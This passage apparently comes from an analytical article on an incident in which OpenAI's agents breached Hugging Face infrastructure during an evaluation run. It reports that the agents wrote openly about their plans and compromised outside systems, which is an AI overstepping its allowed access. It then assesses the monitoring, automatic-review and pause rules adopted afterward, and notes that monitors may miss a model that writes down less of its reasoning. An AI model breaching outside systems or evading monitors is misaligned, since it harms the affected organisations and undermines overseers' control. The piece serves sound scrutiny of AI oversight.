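Dates like these help measure delay, but they don't show which constraint was active, which failed or what ended the access. To establish that, an outside investigator would need the run traces, the test environments' settings and the affected organisations' logs.

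### Changes to monitoring and the evidence for them

After the incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had concentrated on internal coding work, to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It aims to eventually cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

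OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI doesn't describe the test behind the claim or say how many false alarms the monitor produces, and a monitor designed after an incident has the advantage of hindsight. It may also be less likely to catch a model that writes down less of its reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra.

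The evidence for two other safeguards is somewhat better, because OpenAI ran experiments. The first measured how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99 per cent when OpenAI replaced the simple set-up it uses to evaluate research models with the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex coding product. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they execute, on some of the recorded runs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls both results preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed them.

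The new rule on pausing may matter more than the monitor. On 27 June, OpenAI already had an alert and a correct diagnosis, but the run continued because stopping it required someone to decide that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue. However, the rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as serious enough to trigger it, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report.

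According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigation. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the first 285 transcripts would have given a much poorer account of the attack, and the outsiders' sampling test showed how much was missing.
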